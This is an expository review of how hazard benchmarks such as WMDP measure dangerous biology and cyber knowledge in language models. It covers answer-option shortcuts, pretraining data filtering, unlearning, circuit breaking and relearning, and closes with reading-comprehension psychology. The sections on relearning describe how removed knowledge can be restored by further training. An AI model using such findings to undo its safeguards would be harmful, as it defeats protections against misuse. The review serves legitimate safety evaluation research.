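score = (1/*L*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by *L* matters because every extra token lowers the total. If a three-token answer has a probability of 0.5 at each token, its total is −2.08 and its average is −0.69. A ten-token answer with 0.6 at each token has a lower total, −5.11, but a higher average, −0.51.

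O'Brien and colleagues compared their unfiltered model with other small models on the full biology test and the subsets:

| Model (accuracy in per cent) | All questions | Shortcut | Robust | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
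| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

All five models still score far above 25% on the robust questions, so the cues that the three larger models shared can't explain all their correct answers. The ranking is the same in the first three columns, but in the last, Tulu 3 overtakes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3's eight-point lead over O'Brien and colleagues' model disappears.

Llama 3.1's score falls by 26 points between the first column and the last, but this doesn't measure how much the model had relied on shortcuts. Cloze scoring probably understates what a model knows, because a model may know a fact and still give a low probability to the test writer's wording of it, and because it can't work through a problem before answering. Cloze scoring also doesn't remove every cue, since an answer that sounds plausible whatever the question will still score well.

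### Which cues give the answer away?

Length is the easiest cue to check. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reported it in WMDP before *Deep Ignorance* did, finding that the longest option was correct in 42% of the biology questions. The two studies may have measured length differently. Options such as "all of the above" were usually correct, and Gemma 2B, a very small model, tended to choose them regardless of the other options.

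The same study tried all 24 orders of the four options, to rule out a preference for a particular letter. Gemma 2B answered 172 questions correctly in every order. With the question removed, it still answered 39 of those correctly in every order, and 72 correctly in at least 20 orders. A very small model that is right so consistently without the question probably gets many of those answers from the wording of the options.

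There is less evidence for the cyber questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined a model's answers to 28 questions after unlearning and an attempt to reverse it. Accuracy rose on 21 of the questions. The longest option was correct for 52% of those 21, compared with 14% (one question) of the other seven. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. If the gap is not due to chance, some of the knowledge that seemed to return was only successful guessing.

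Other cues appear only when the options are seen together. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open-weight models only the options from three general tests. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. The researchers then showed three of the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC (school science) and MMLU, the models did worse than when they saw all the options together, so they must have been comparing them. Results on HellaSwag were mixed, and two models did better when they saw single options. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, which may have left a difference in style.

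One way to compare the options is to pick the odd one out. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), a follow-up with newer models, describes a school-science question whose correct answer, a car engine, was the only option not found in a kitchen. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for that reason without seeing the question. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model wrongly chose a glass bottle.

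A model can also try to work out the missing question. In the 2024 study, the models wrote a question that would fit the options and then answered it. This worked about as well as choosing an option directly on ARC and MMLU, and in 11 of 12 combinations it worked better than giving the model an unrelated question from the same test. The researchers examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 70B had written an answerable question and reached the correct option. In 42% of them, its question had the same meaning as the hidden one, though never the same wording.

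Memorised answers could also explain this success, so Balepur and colleagues tested for memorisation. They gave the models each question with four blank options, or with the correct answer printed four times, and asked which letter was the answer. Only a model that had memorised the answer key could do well, and no model clearly did. The test would not detect a model that had seen the questions with their options in a different order.

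### Hiding the options instead

Removing the answer options from a multiple-choice question forces a model to produce the answer itself. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models this way on 2,576 medical exam questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each written answer matched the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them, and every model lost at least about 24 percentage points. The two models trained specially for medicine lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

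Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that much of a multiple-choice score reflects the ability to use the options. Other factors explain part of the 31-point fall. Correcting 82.3% for blind guessing gives 76.4%, so guessing accounts for about six of those points. Recalling a name is also harder than recognising it, for doctors as well as models, and recognition still requires knowledge. Finally, some exam questions have several defensible answers until the options narrow them down. O'Brien and colleagues set aside 15% of WMDP's biology questions because those questions depended on their options, but the medical comparison used every question.

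The automatic judge adds uncertainty. An independent veterinarian agreed with it on 49 of 50 verdicts that Nananukul and Kejriwal sampled. But in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) found that a different judge was more lenient than medical experts, accepting 270 of 743 sampled written answers while the experts accepted 220. A lenient judge would make the drop look too small. Lasik and colleagues also made other format changes, such as replacing the correct option with "none of the answers is correct". Across these harder formats, the best of their 21 models lost 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones.

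In the medical comparison, each developer's larger model outscored its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with the answer options shown and 13.4 points without them. Showing the options therefore made the weaker models look closer to the stronger ones than they were. If the same holds for hazard tests, a multiple-choice score will overstate the knowledge of a small open-weight model more than that of a leading model.

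### Students who never saw the passage

Psychologists debated a similar question about human readers decades ago. The reading section of the SAT gives students a passage and multiple-choice questions about it. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments with 197 college students, who answered the questions without the passages and still scored well above chance. Students with higher verbal SAT scores also got more questions right without the passages, and questions that were hard with a passage tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that the section depended substantially on things other than understanding the passages.

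After revising the SAT, its owners checked again whether students could answer the reading questions without the passages. *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (Powers and Wilson, 1993) compared 350 high-school students who answered without the passages with 10,000 who had taken the test normally. The 350 did better than chance, but Education Week (1994) reported that on some questions their share of correct answers was as much as 21 percentage points lower. A later study of the revised exam, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, judged more than 60% of the questions flawed.

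Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, reanalysed the critical studies for ETS, which develops the exam. They examined how other questions on the same passage help a student who is guessing. Five questions about one missing text can reveal much of what it was about. In *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, Katz's group answered an earlier paper by the same two researchers and gave more weight to the correlation between scores with and without passages than to students' above-chance scores. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because students who read well also tend to know more and guess better.

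The comparison with WMDP is limited. The students saw the questions without the text, while O'Brien and colleagues' three models were not shown the questions. More importantly, the SAT is meant to measure understanding of a passage, so a student who answers from background knowledge avoids what it tests. A model that uses subject knowledge to choose between WMDP's options is still using what that test is meant to measure.

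### When guessing takes knowledge

The invented question about sweet dough shows how the design of the options decides what a guesser can use. All four of its options (dead yeast, cold dough, too much sugar, weak flour) are real reasons why dough rises slowly, so without the question a trained baker has only their length to go by. Suppose instead that the options were these:

> A. Salt feeds the yeast.
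>
> B. A large amount of sugar slows ordinary yeast.
>
> C. Yeast dies as soon as dough goes into the fridge.
>
> D. Rye flour makes stronger gluten than wheat flour.

Only B is true, so the baker can use her knowledge of baking to choose it without seeing the question. An options-only check would class this as a shortcut question, even though someone who knew nothing about dough would have to guess.

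Models do appear to use this kind of knowledge. For the 2025 study, the researchers read 180 explanations that three models had written while choosing from ARC options alone. The models recalled facts, rejected options they judged false, noticed what several options had in common, guessed the question, or relied on superficial cues such as which number looked "messiest". Superficial cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When models tried to guess the question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones. A written explanation may not describe how a model chose, and Balepur and colleagues treat theirs as soft evidence, though the models did mention cues that the researchers had planted. A bigger limitation for hazard tests is that most models know school science well, so their success on ARC is weak evidence of how they would choose between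 options on specialised virology.

A model's ability to reconstruct the question is just as hard to interpret. Nananukul and Kejriwal's best models could reconstruct about a quarter of the medical questions from the options alone. The researchers treat this as a rough sign that a model has seen the question before, but acknowledge that the model might have inferred the question instead. Multiple-choice accuracy was modestly higher on the questions models could reconstruct (88.4%) than on the others (81.0%). Familiarity may not explain all of that gap, because easier questions may also be easier to reconstruct.

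*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, offers a way to sort these cases. Three models choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and an AI judge compares each guess with the original. If the meanings match, the toolkit treats the correct answer as less of a problem, on the grounds that the model has in effect answered the intended question. Applying this to WMDP's 405 shortcut questions would help, but a match could still come from a memorised question, and the baker who picks the only true statement might never guess the question.

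A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) compared models on an ordinary test and on a contrast set, a group of questions designed to make options-only shortcuts fail. The models' ranking did not depend mainly on their skill with options. This supports using multiple-choice tests to compare models. But a developer deciding whether a model has too much hazardous knowledge also needs the score itself to be accurate, and shortcuts can raise every model's score without changing the ranking.

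Wording probably gives away the answers to some of the 405 shortcut questions, since Gemma 2B was consistent even when it wasn't shown the question. Subject knowledge seems to help with others, because the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without dual-use biology did markedly worse on these questions than their unfiltered model.

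## What happens to hazard scores when the training material is changed?

The models in that last comparison come from an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained a set of language models from scratch and varied only the training documents. All the models had the same design, 6.9 billion parameters and the same settings. The researchers trained one model on an unfiltered collection of text and the others on the same collection with documents on dual-use biology removed.

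Every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. Of the last 50 billion, half came from web pages and most of the rest from scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of following instructions. The filtered models trained on a little of their text twice to reach the same total, since less training data might have lowered their scores on everything.

### What the filters took out, and what the models lost

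The main filter flagged any document containing at least two of about 6,000 technical terms, which a language model had compiled from scientific papers that WMDP's makers collected on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues' "strong filter" dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the last. Their "weak filter" did the same in the first phase. In the last phase, it passed flagged documents to a classifier (a small model trained to sort relevant papers from other text), which cleared about half of them, so the weak filter removed only 4.96% of documents.

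| Accuracy in per cent | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Shortcut questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| Robust questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Cloze questions | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (reading a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
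| HellaSwag (everyday inference) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

The biology scores fell by 8 to 24 percentage points, depending on the filter and the type of question, while the general scores barely fell. LAMBADA is the general test that comes closest to measuring comprehension. It asks for the last word of a passage, and the passages were chosen so that people can guess the word only after reading the whole passage. Neither filter lowered the LAMBADA score. The seven-point rise under the weak filter probably means little, because O'Brien and colleagues report 51.9% for the unfiltered model in another comparison.

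The drop in biology is too large to be explained by chance in the selection of questions. A score near 34% on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the robust scores fell by about nine points. Scores would also vary somewhat if the same model were trained twice, and each filter setting was tested with only one model. But two further combinations of the filters gave robust scores of 35.3% and 36.8%, so all four filtered models scored well below the unfiltered one.

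The model trained with the weak filter answered about 148 fewer biology questions correctly than the unfiltered model. Of these, 81 were in the robust subset and 67 were shortcut questions, so discarding all the shortcut questions would hide nearly half of the filter's visible effect.

The filtered models still scored about 34% on the robust questions, roughly ten points above blind guessing. They may have worked some answers out from ordinary biology, but weaker cues in the options could account for the whole margin: Llama 3.3 reached 33.5% on the same questions without seeing them. The cloze scores favour the duller explanation. Once the models could no longer compare options, their accuracy dropped to about the 25% expected from chance. For models this small, then, inference from general science seems to contribute little to a WMDP biology score. (Cloze scoring would miss step-by-step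 inference in a stronger model.)

O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether the filters had removed quiz-like documents and left the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened with the same list of terms. Each model gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points.

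Dropping 8% of documents hurt performance in one subject and left everything else alone. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts because only a small part of the training text contains them. They contrast such facts with tendencies like rudeness, which filtering has not reliably suppressed. General comprehension is presumably more like these tendencies. A model can learn to follow an argument from almost any text, so filtering with a list of terms would not remove that ability.

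### Supplying the missing text

A second test in the same study separates knowledge from comprehension more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on the removed subject. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested the models both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract supplied.

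The filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book test. O'Brien and colleagues report that it scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test, which supplied an abstract. They suggest that the best answers may combine knowledge from training with information from the abstract, which would leave the filtered model at a small disadvantage.

This is the most direct evidence that a model can have general comprehension without specialised knowledge. The correlations between benchmarks came from models whose knowledge and reasoning had improved together, whereas here the researchers changed only the training documents. The filtered model lacked the facts but could still find them in a text it was given.

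The open-book test requires only modest comprehension, however. If a non-expert finds a question trivial with the abstract, a model can often answer it by finding the matching sentence. Success shows that the filtered model can extract a stated fact from technical prose, but not that it could combine facts from several papers or notice that one of them was wrong. The experiment also separates knowledge from comprehension in only one direction, since it includes no model that knows the biology but reads badly.

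For a developer, the result means that a closed-book score measures the model alone and may not apply to the product, because a filtered model connected to a search engine can look up part of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, which limits how much the model adds. They also suggest that a company could use this arrangement to keep sensitive documents in a separate database and give the model access only when it is working for trusted users.

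The open-book test can also show whether a model lacks knowledge or is prevented from using it. O'Brien and colleagues applied a safeguard called circuit breaking to some of their models after training, which disrupts a model's internal processing when the text concerns a chosen subject. Like the filtered models, these models did badly on biology closed-book, but they also did badly open-book, even though the answer was provided. A closed-book hazard score alone would not have distinguished the filtered models, which lacked the facts, from the circuit-broken ones, which couldn't use them.

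### Anthropic's filtering experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a smaller effect from a similar experiment run at about the same time. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, including material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for only one model in each pair. Accuracy on WMDP was 33.7% with the material and 30.8% without it (each ±0.4 points). The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction because the margin over blind guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed 42% of the margin on all biology questions.

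Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 33.7% on its WMDP questions, which left little room for filtering to lower the score. Always choosing the longest option does much better, scoring 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Chen and colleagues call the model medium-sized but don't give its exact size. The experiment confirms that filtering affects the score, but a model this weak can't show how much of a strong model's score depends on the same documents.

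The researchers could adjust the filter's strictness by moving a threshold. Among the harmless tests, stricter settings lowered scores most in ordinary chemistry and biology. No harmless test score fell significantly at the setting that produced the headline figure. That setting was one of several, so a repeat at the same setting might find a somewhat smaller benefit.

One of Chen and colleagues' filters failed. Models trained on the text it left scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered text. To design the filter, Chen and colleagues had compared several classifiers on sample documents written by a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what to flag did best. It was too expensive to run on the full collection, so they used it to double-check documents that a cheaper classifier had already flagged. They suspect the filter failed because real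 training documents differ too much from the samples. Evidently, a filter that has been tested on samples still needs to be tested by training a model on the filtered text.

### What unlearning takes with it

Training a new model for every filter is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues had a computing contract worth $476,000 for all their training runs. Unlearning costs much less because it starts from a finished model. The method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP trains the model further, aiming to move its internal activity towards that of a novice on text about the chosen subject and keep it unchanged on ordinary text. They applied it to two open-weight models, Zephyr 7B and the larger Yi 34B. Their first results, on the earlier and longer version of WMDP, were as follows.

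| Accuracy in per cent | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi 34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi 34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Unlearning looks far more effective than filtering on these figures, since it lowered Zephyr's biology score by 36 points and its MMLU score by less than two. But the MMLU average covers 57 subjects, so a collapse in one or two hardly changes it. Li and colleagues checked the subjects closest to those they had targeted. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but its scores on MMLU's virology and computer-security questions dropped sharply. They acknowledge that the method removed introductory knowledge that a model should keep. They did not try unlearning on chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would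 justify the damage to general ability.

The biology scores after unlearning also seem too low to be explained by lost knowledge alone. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had barely encountered the subject, still scored about 40% on WMDP's biology questions, helped by clues in the options. Zephyr scored 29.3% after unlearning. The comparison is loose because Zephyr is a different model and took a longer version of the test, but a model that had only lost some knowledge of virology should still spot a suspiciously long answer about as well as before. A score near 25% suggests that unlearning also disturbed how Zephyr handled the questions, whatever it did to the model's knowledge. Circuit breaking, which also alters internal activity, disturbed how questions were handled on the open-book test.

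If so, a developer can't attribute the whole fall from 65.5% to 29.3% to the loss of hazardous knowledge. Some of the lost points came from knowledge of introductory virology, and some probably came from ordinary test-taking skill.

### Relearning as a test of what is left

Researchers test whether an unlearned model has kept some of its knowledge by training it further and watching how quickly its scores return. Similarly, a person who seems to have lost all their school French may recover it in a fortnight abroad, far faster than a beginner could learn it, which shows that some of it had remained.

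Li and colleagues had also looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier to pick out the correct answer from the unlearned model's internal activity. It did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that the unlearning method had done more than mask the knowledge. But knowledge that a simple classifier can't detect can still be easy to restore.

What a relearning test can show depends on the text used for retraining. If researchers retrain a model on a chapter about yeast and then ask about yeast, a good score may only mean that the chapter taught it the answers. If they retrain it on a chapter about flour and its knowledge of yeast comes back, the chapter can't have been the source, so the knowledge must have survived in the model. The evidence is clearest when the text has no connection to the subject.

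O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on general encyclopaedia text. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their biology scores, whereas the filtered models did not improve. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, reports that training on mathematics similarly raised WMDP accuracy for five of six unlearning methods, but adds that multiple-choice accuracy can overstate the recovery. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger, among others, as evidence that unlearned knowledge often remains available, and give this as a reason to filter the data instead.

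O'Brien and colleagues further trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of papers on the missing subject, taken from the same collection that WMDP's makers had used to write the questions. The models improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model. A model that had kept the knowledge in some hidden form should have caught up quickly, so the slow recovery is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

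In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. They compared the later version of WMDP's unlearning method with two kinds of filtering. One dropped whole medical documents, and the other worked word by word, removing medical passages from documents that were otherwise kept.

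After unlearning, the model was much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models, so it seemed to have the least medical knowledge. But it also recovered fastest. At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, it needed only about a thirteenth as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as the model filtered by removing medical words did. A low score immediately after an intervention is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge a model has lost.

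Document filtering did less well in this comparison. The model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much text to relearn the subject as the unlearned model did, a far smaller advantage for filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found. The studies differ in subject, unlearning method and measure of recovery (Rathi and Radford measured how well the models predicted medical text), so their results don't directly contradict each other. The smaller advantage may be partly because whole-document filters leave medical passages in other documents. Whether filtered models relearn slowly depends a good deal on how thorough the filter was.

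### Adding material instead of removing it

The relearning tests confirm that adding specialised documents raises hazard scores, the opposite effect to filtering them out. O'Brien and colleagues instead added papers on the removed subject that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to make the specialised information wrong. They mixed these papers into the last phase of a filtered model's training, hoping that training on false information would protect the model better than filtering alone.

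Training on the false papers, which were meant to contain no correct specialised information, often raised the biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues did not expect this and can only speculate about why. They suggest that text resembling biology may have made the models more sensitive to the field's vocabulary, which helped them exploit clues in the questions. Some correct biology also survived the rewriting, because one version of the instructions told Claude to leave common knowledge alone. Under either explanation, a higher hazard score after specialised training doesn't establish how much a model has learned.

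Researchers could settle the matter by giving one copy of a model more practice in general reasoning, training another copy on specialised text, and then giving both the same hazard test. Cyber security most needs this comparison, because much of what helps an attacker is ordinary programming. The filtering experiments don't help there, because O'Brien and colleagues removed biology, Chen and colleagues removed material on weapons, and Rathi and Radford removed medicine. Li and colleagues lowered cyber scores by unlearning, but the model also lost knowledge of introductory computer security, which makes the result hard to interpret. A rising cyber score could come from better coding and reasoning, from more security material in the training text, or from both, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

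Outsiders also rarely know what a developer's training text contained. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered its open-weight model's training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that the large companies are very secretive about this filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who mention filtering don't say precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

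### Would a stronger model work out what was removed?

The models whose biology scores dropped with filtering were weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 550 billion tokens, once their unfiltered model had passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scores 72%. A model that could reason at length from school biology might recover many of the answers that the 6.9-billion-parameter models lost. The experiment can't rule this out, because its models can't reason in this way.

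Rathi and Radford give the best public evidence on how scale affects filtering. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally well. To match the largest filtered model, an unfiltered one would have needed less than one seven-thousandth of the computation if the filter removed medical words, and about a thirtieth if it removed whole documents. Both gaps widened as the models grew, so filtering became more effective with scale.

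That does not mean that larger filtered models knew less medicine than smaller ones. Suppose that the prediction error of unfiltered models falls with training compute *C* as *aC*^(−α), and that of filtered models as *bC*^(−β), where β is smaller than α. Setting the two errors equal gives the slowdown:

slowdown = (*b*/*a*)^(1/α) × *C*^(1 − β/α)

The exponent on *C* is positive, so the slowdown grows with compute even though the filtered models keep improving. If β were half of α, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger, but the filtered model would still predict medical text better than before. Rathi and Radford found smaller exponents for filtered models. The gap with unfiltered models widens, but a developer worried about misuse cares about the filtered model's absolute performance, which can keep rising.

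The results on medical exams were less ambiguous. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in science or the humanities and only a slight one in biology. Their free-form answers to common health questions were often fluent but nonsensical, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These models were trained on biology but could not work out the missing medical knowledge from it. That is unsurprising for models with 1.8 billion parameters, and it is little evidence about models that can reason at length.

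Public work on filtering has not moved much beyond this scale. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), a paper on models trained on protein sequences, still named Rathi and Radford's study as the most relevant to the question of scaling. O'Brien and colleagues' models are larger, but they are all the same size, so they can't show a trend with scale.

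Imperfect filters add to the uncertainty. When O'Brien and colleagues checked their list of terms against labelled documents, it caught 98% of the relevant ones, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant once the sample included ordinary web pages. It often flagged non-technical articles about the COVID-19 pandemic. The filtered models therefore lost some ordinary material as well as specialised papers, and part of the drop in their hazard scores may be due to missing background knowledge. MMLU's biology questions offered a check on this, but O'Brien and colleagues excluded virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP, so the check can't show whether filtering preserved the introductory virology that unlearning damaged.

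The list of terms also came from papers on which the test was based. The experiment is therefore a fair way to check whether those documents matter to the score, but it probably overstates how well filtering would work as a safeguard, since a developer would not know in advance which questions a malicious user might ask.

Some knowledge gets past any filter. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on English documents, learned basic French from the French phrases quoted in them. More capable models may learn more from so few examples. If a model trained on filtered text answers a hazard question correctly, it could have inferred the answer from general science or learned it from a sentence the filter missed. The developer would have to search the training text to find out which.

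Filtering may also affect comprehension within the subject that was filtered out. Rathi and Radford tested whether they could tell from a model's internal activity what kind of text it was reading. With filtered models, they could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as with unfiltered ones, but they had much more trouble separating papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The filtered models' internal activity carried less information about which branch of medicine a text came from.

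## What does the psychology of reading say about comprehension and prior knowledge?

Rathi and Radford's filtered models, which were trained on little medical text, had trouble distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. Psychologists have long reported something similar in people, who understand less of a text when they know little about its subject, even if they know every word. If the same is true of language models, any test of how well they understand technical text partly measures their knowledge of its subject.

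### Wording, statements and situation

Much of this research builds on the psychologist Walter Kintsch's distinction between three levels at which a reader can represent a text. Graesser and Zwaan summarise these levels. The surface code is the exact wording, which people usually retain only for the clause they are reading. The textbase holds the statements that the text makes, without their wording, and the few inferences needed to connect them. The third level is the situation model, a term that Kintsch and Teun van Dijk introduced in 1983. Gernsbacher quotes their definition of it as "the cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation" that a text describes. Readers build this model from the text and what they already know.

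*Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (McClelland, Hill and colleagues, 2020) describes a memory experiment by John Bransford and colleagues that tested whether people remember a sentence's wording or the situation it describes. Some people heard that two frogs rested beside a floating log and a fish swam under *it*. When they later heard a version in which the fish swam under *them*, they said it was not the same sentence. Others heard that the frogs rested *on* the log, and they accepted the changed version as the original. When the frogs are on the log, a fish that swims under the log also swims under the frogs, so both versions describe the same situation, and these people no longer remembered which word they had heard.

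A short recipe shows what each level is good for.

> Feed the starter and leave the jar on the counter overnight. In the morning, drop a spoonful into a bowl of water. If it sinks, wait before you mix the dough.

| Level | A question it can answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface code | Does the recipe say "jar" or "pot"? | "Jar" |
| Textbase | What should you do if the spoonful sinks? | Wait |
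| Situation model | The kitchen was freezing overnight. What will the spoonful probably do? | Sink |

The last answer appears nowhere in the recipe. To reach it, a reader must know that a starter is a mixture of flour, water and live yeast, that gas from the yeast makes it float, and that cold yeast produces little gas. Someone who has never baked can answer the second question, because the answer is in the recipe. But they still have to make small inferences, of the kind that Kintsch and Rawson say are often necessary to make a text coherent. They must work out that "it" means the spoonful and that the spoonful is of starter.

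Most of O'Brien and colleagues' open-book questions were of the second kind, so their filtered model's success on them shows that it could form a textbase but provides little evidence about its situation models.

### How a reader settles on a meaning

Earlier theories held that a reader's general knowledge of a topic restricts inferences to the relevant ones from the outset. Comprehension turned out to be more flexible, and Kintsch (1988), in *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension*, proposed a two-step process. During *construction*, the reader forms the text's statements and, in parallel, many inferences and associations, whether they are relevant or not. During *integration*, as Kintsch (2005) explains, ideas that go together strengthen each other, and those that do not fit the context quickly lose their activation. For example, the word "starter" may bring to mind both the first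 course of a meal and a part of a car before the meanings that do not fit the context fade.

A miniature version needs only four ideas. Two come from the recipe ("starter" and "dough") and two are possible meanings of "starter" (a sourdough culture and a first course). Ideas that go together have a link of +1. These links join "starter" to "dough" and to both of its meanings, and "dough" to the sourdough culture. The two rival meanings have a link of −1. All four ideas begin with an activation of 1. In each round, every idea adds the activation of its neighbours, multiplied by the link, to its own:

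new *a*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ

Dividing all four results by the largest keeps the numbers from growing without limit. The value for the sourdough culture is 0.50 after one round, 0.80 after three and 0.96 after seven, while the value for the first course is 0.25, 0.17 and 0.04. The word "dough" has therefore settled the meaning of "starter", which the recipe never defines.

A reader who has never heard of sourdough can't activate that meaning of "starter". With no competing meaning, the activation of "first course" settles at 0.71. A skilled reader may well notice that people don't leave a first course in a jar overnight, but that doesn't tell her what a sourdough starter is.

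### A passage without a topic

Bransford and Marcia Johnson showed in 1972 that readers can do little with a textbase alone. *Some context on context* (Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn, 2020) reprints two of their passages. One describes a procedure that begins, "First you arrange things into different groups depending on their makeup." It warns against doing too many things at once but never names the things. The words are ordinary and the sentences are grammatical, yet most people can't tell what the passage describes until they learn that it is about washing clothes.

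The other passage describes what could go wrong if some balloons popped or an electric wire broke. Students listened to it, rated how easy it was to understand, and wrote down as many of its ideas as they could. Some first saw a picture of the scene, in which a man serenades a woman in a tall building through a loudspeaker held up by balloons. They understood and remembered more than students who never saw the picture. They also did better than students who saw it only after hearing the passage, so the picture must have helped while they were listening, not just when they were recalling the passage.

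The students in the laundry case knew how to wash clothes but had no sign that this knowledge applied. A wrong answer on a technical test can have the same cause, so a low score does not prove that the knowledge is missing. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn add that naming the topic would have helped very little if the students had not known the words.

### Poor readers who know baseball

Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, compared people with different amounts of prior knowledge, whereas Bransford and Johnson had varied whether people could use theirs. They gave 624 pupils at an American middle school a multiple-choice test on baseball, which teachers read aloud so that weak readers would not be at a disadvantage. Recht and Leslie then chose 64 pupils who had scored high or low on this test and were also good or poor readers (above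 the 70th or below the 30th percentile in reading comprehension), with 16 in each of the four groups.

Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning in five parts. After each part, the pupil re-enacted the action with wooden players on a model field, then retold it aloud. At the end, pupils summarised the whole account and sorted 22 of its sentences by importance.

| Average score | Good readers, know baseball | Poor readers, know baseball | Good readers, don't | Poor readers, don't |
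|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct moves (of 40) | 31.4 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| Statements retold (of 197) | 131.5 | 113.8 | 68.4 | 48.4 |
| Statements in summary (of 197) | 35.3 | 30.4 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| Sentences sorted as experts did (of 16) | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

In Recht and Leslie's study, poor readers who knew baseball retold 45 more statements from the passage than good readers who did not. A school that used this passage as a reading test would have ranked many pupils by their knowledge of baseball. Recht and Leslie found a significant effect of knowledge on every measure and no significant overall effect of reading ability. They concluded that knowledge could make up for poor readers' weakness.

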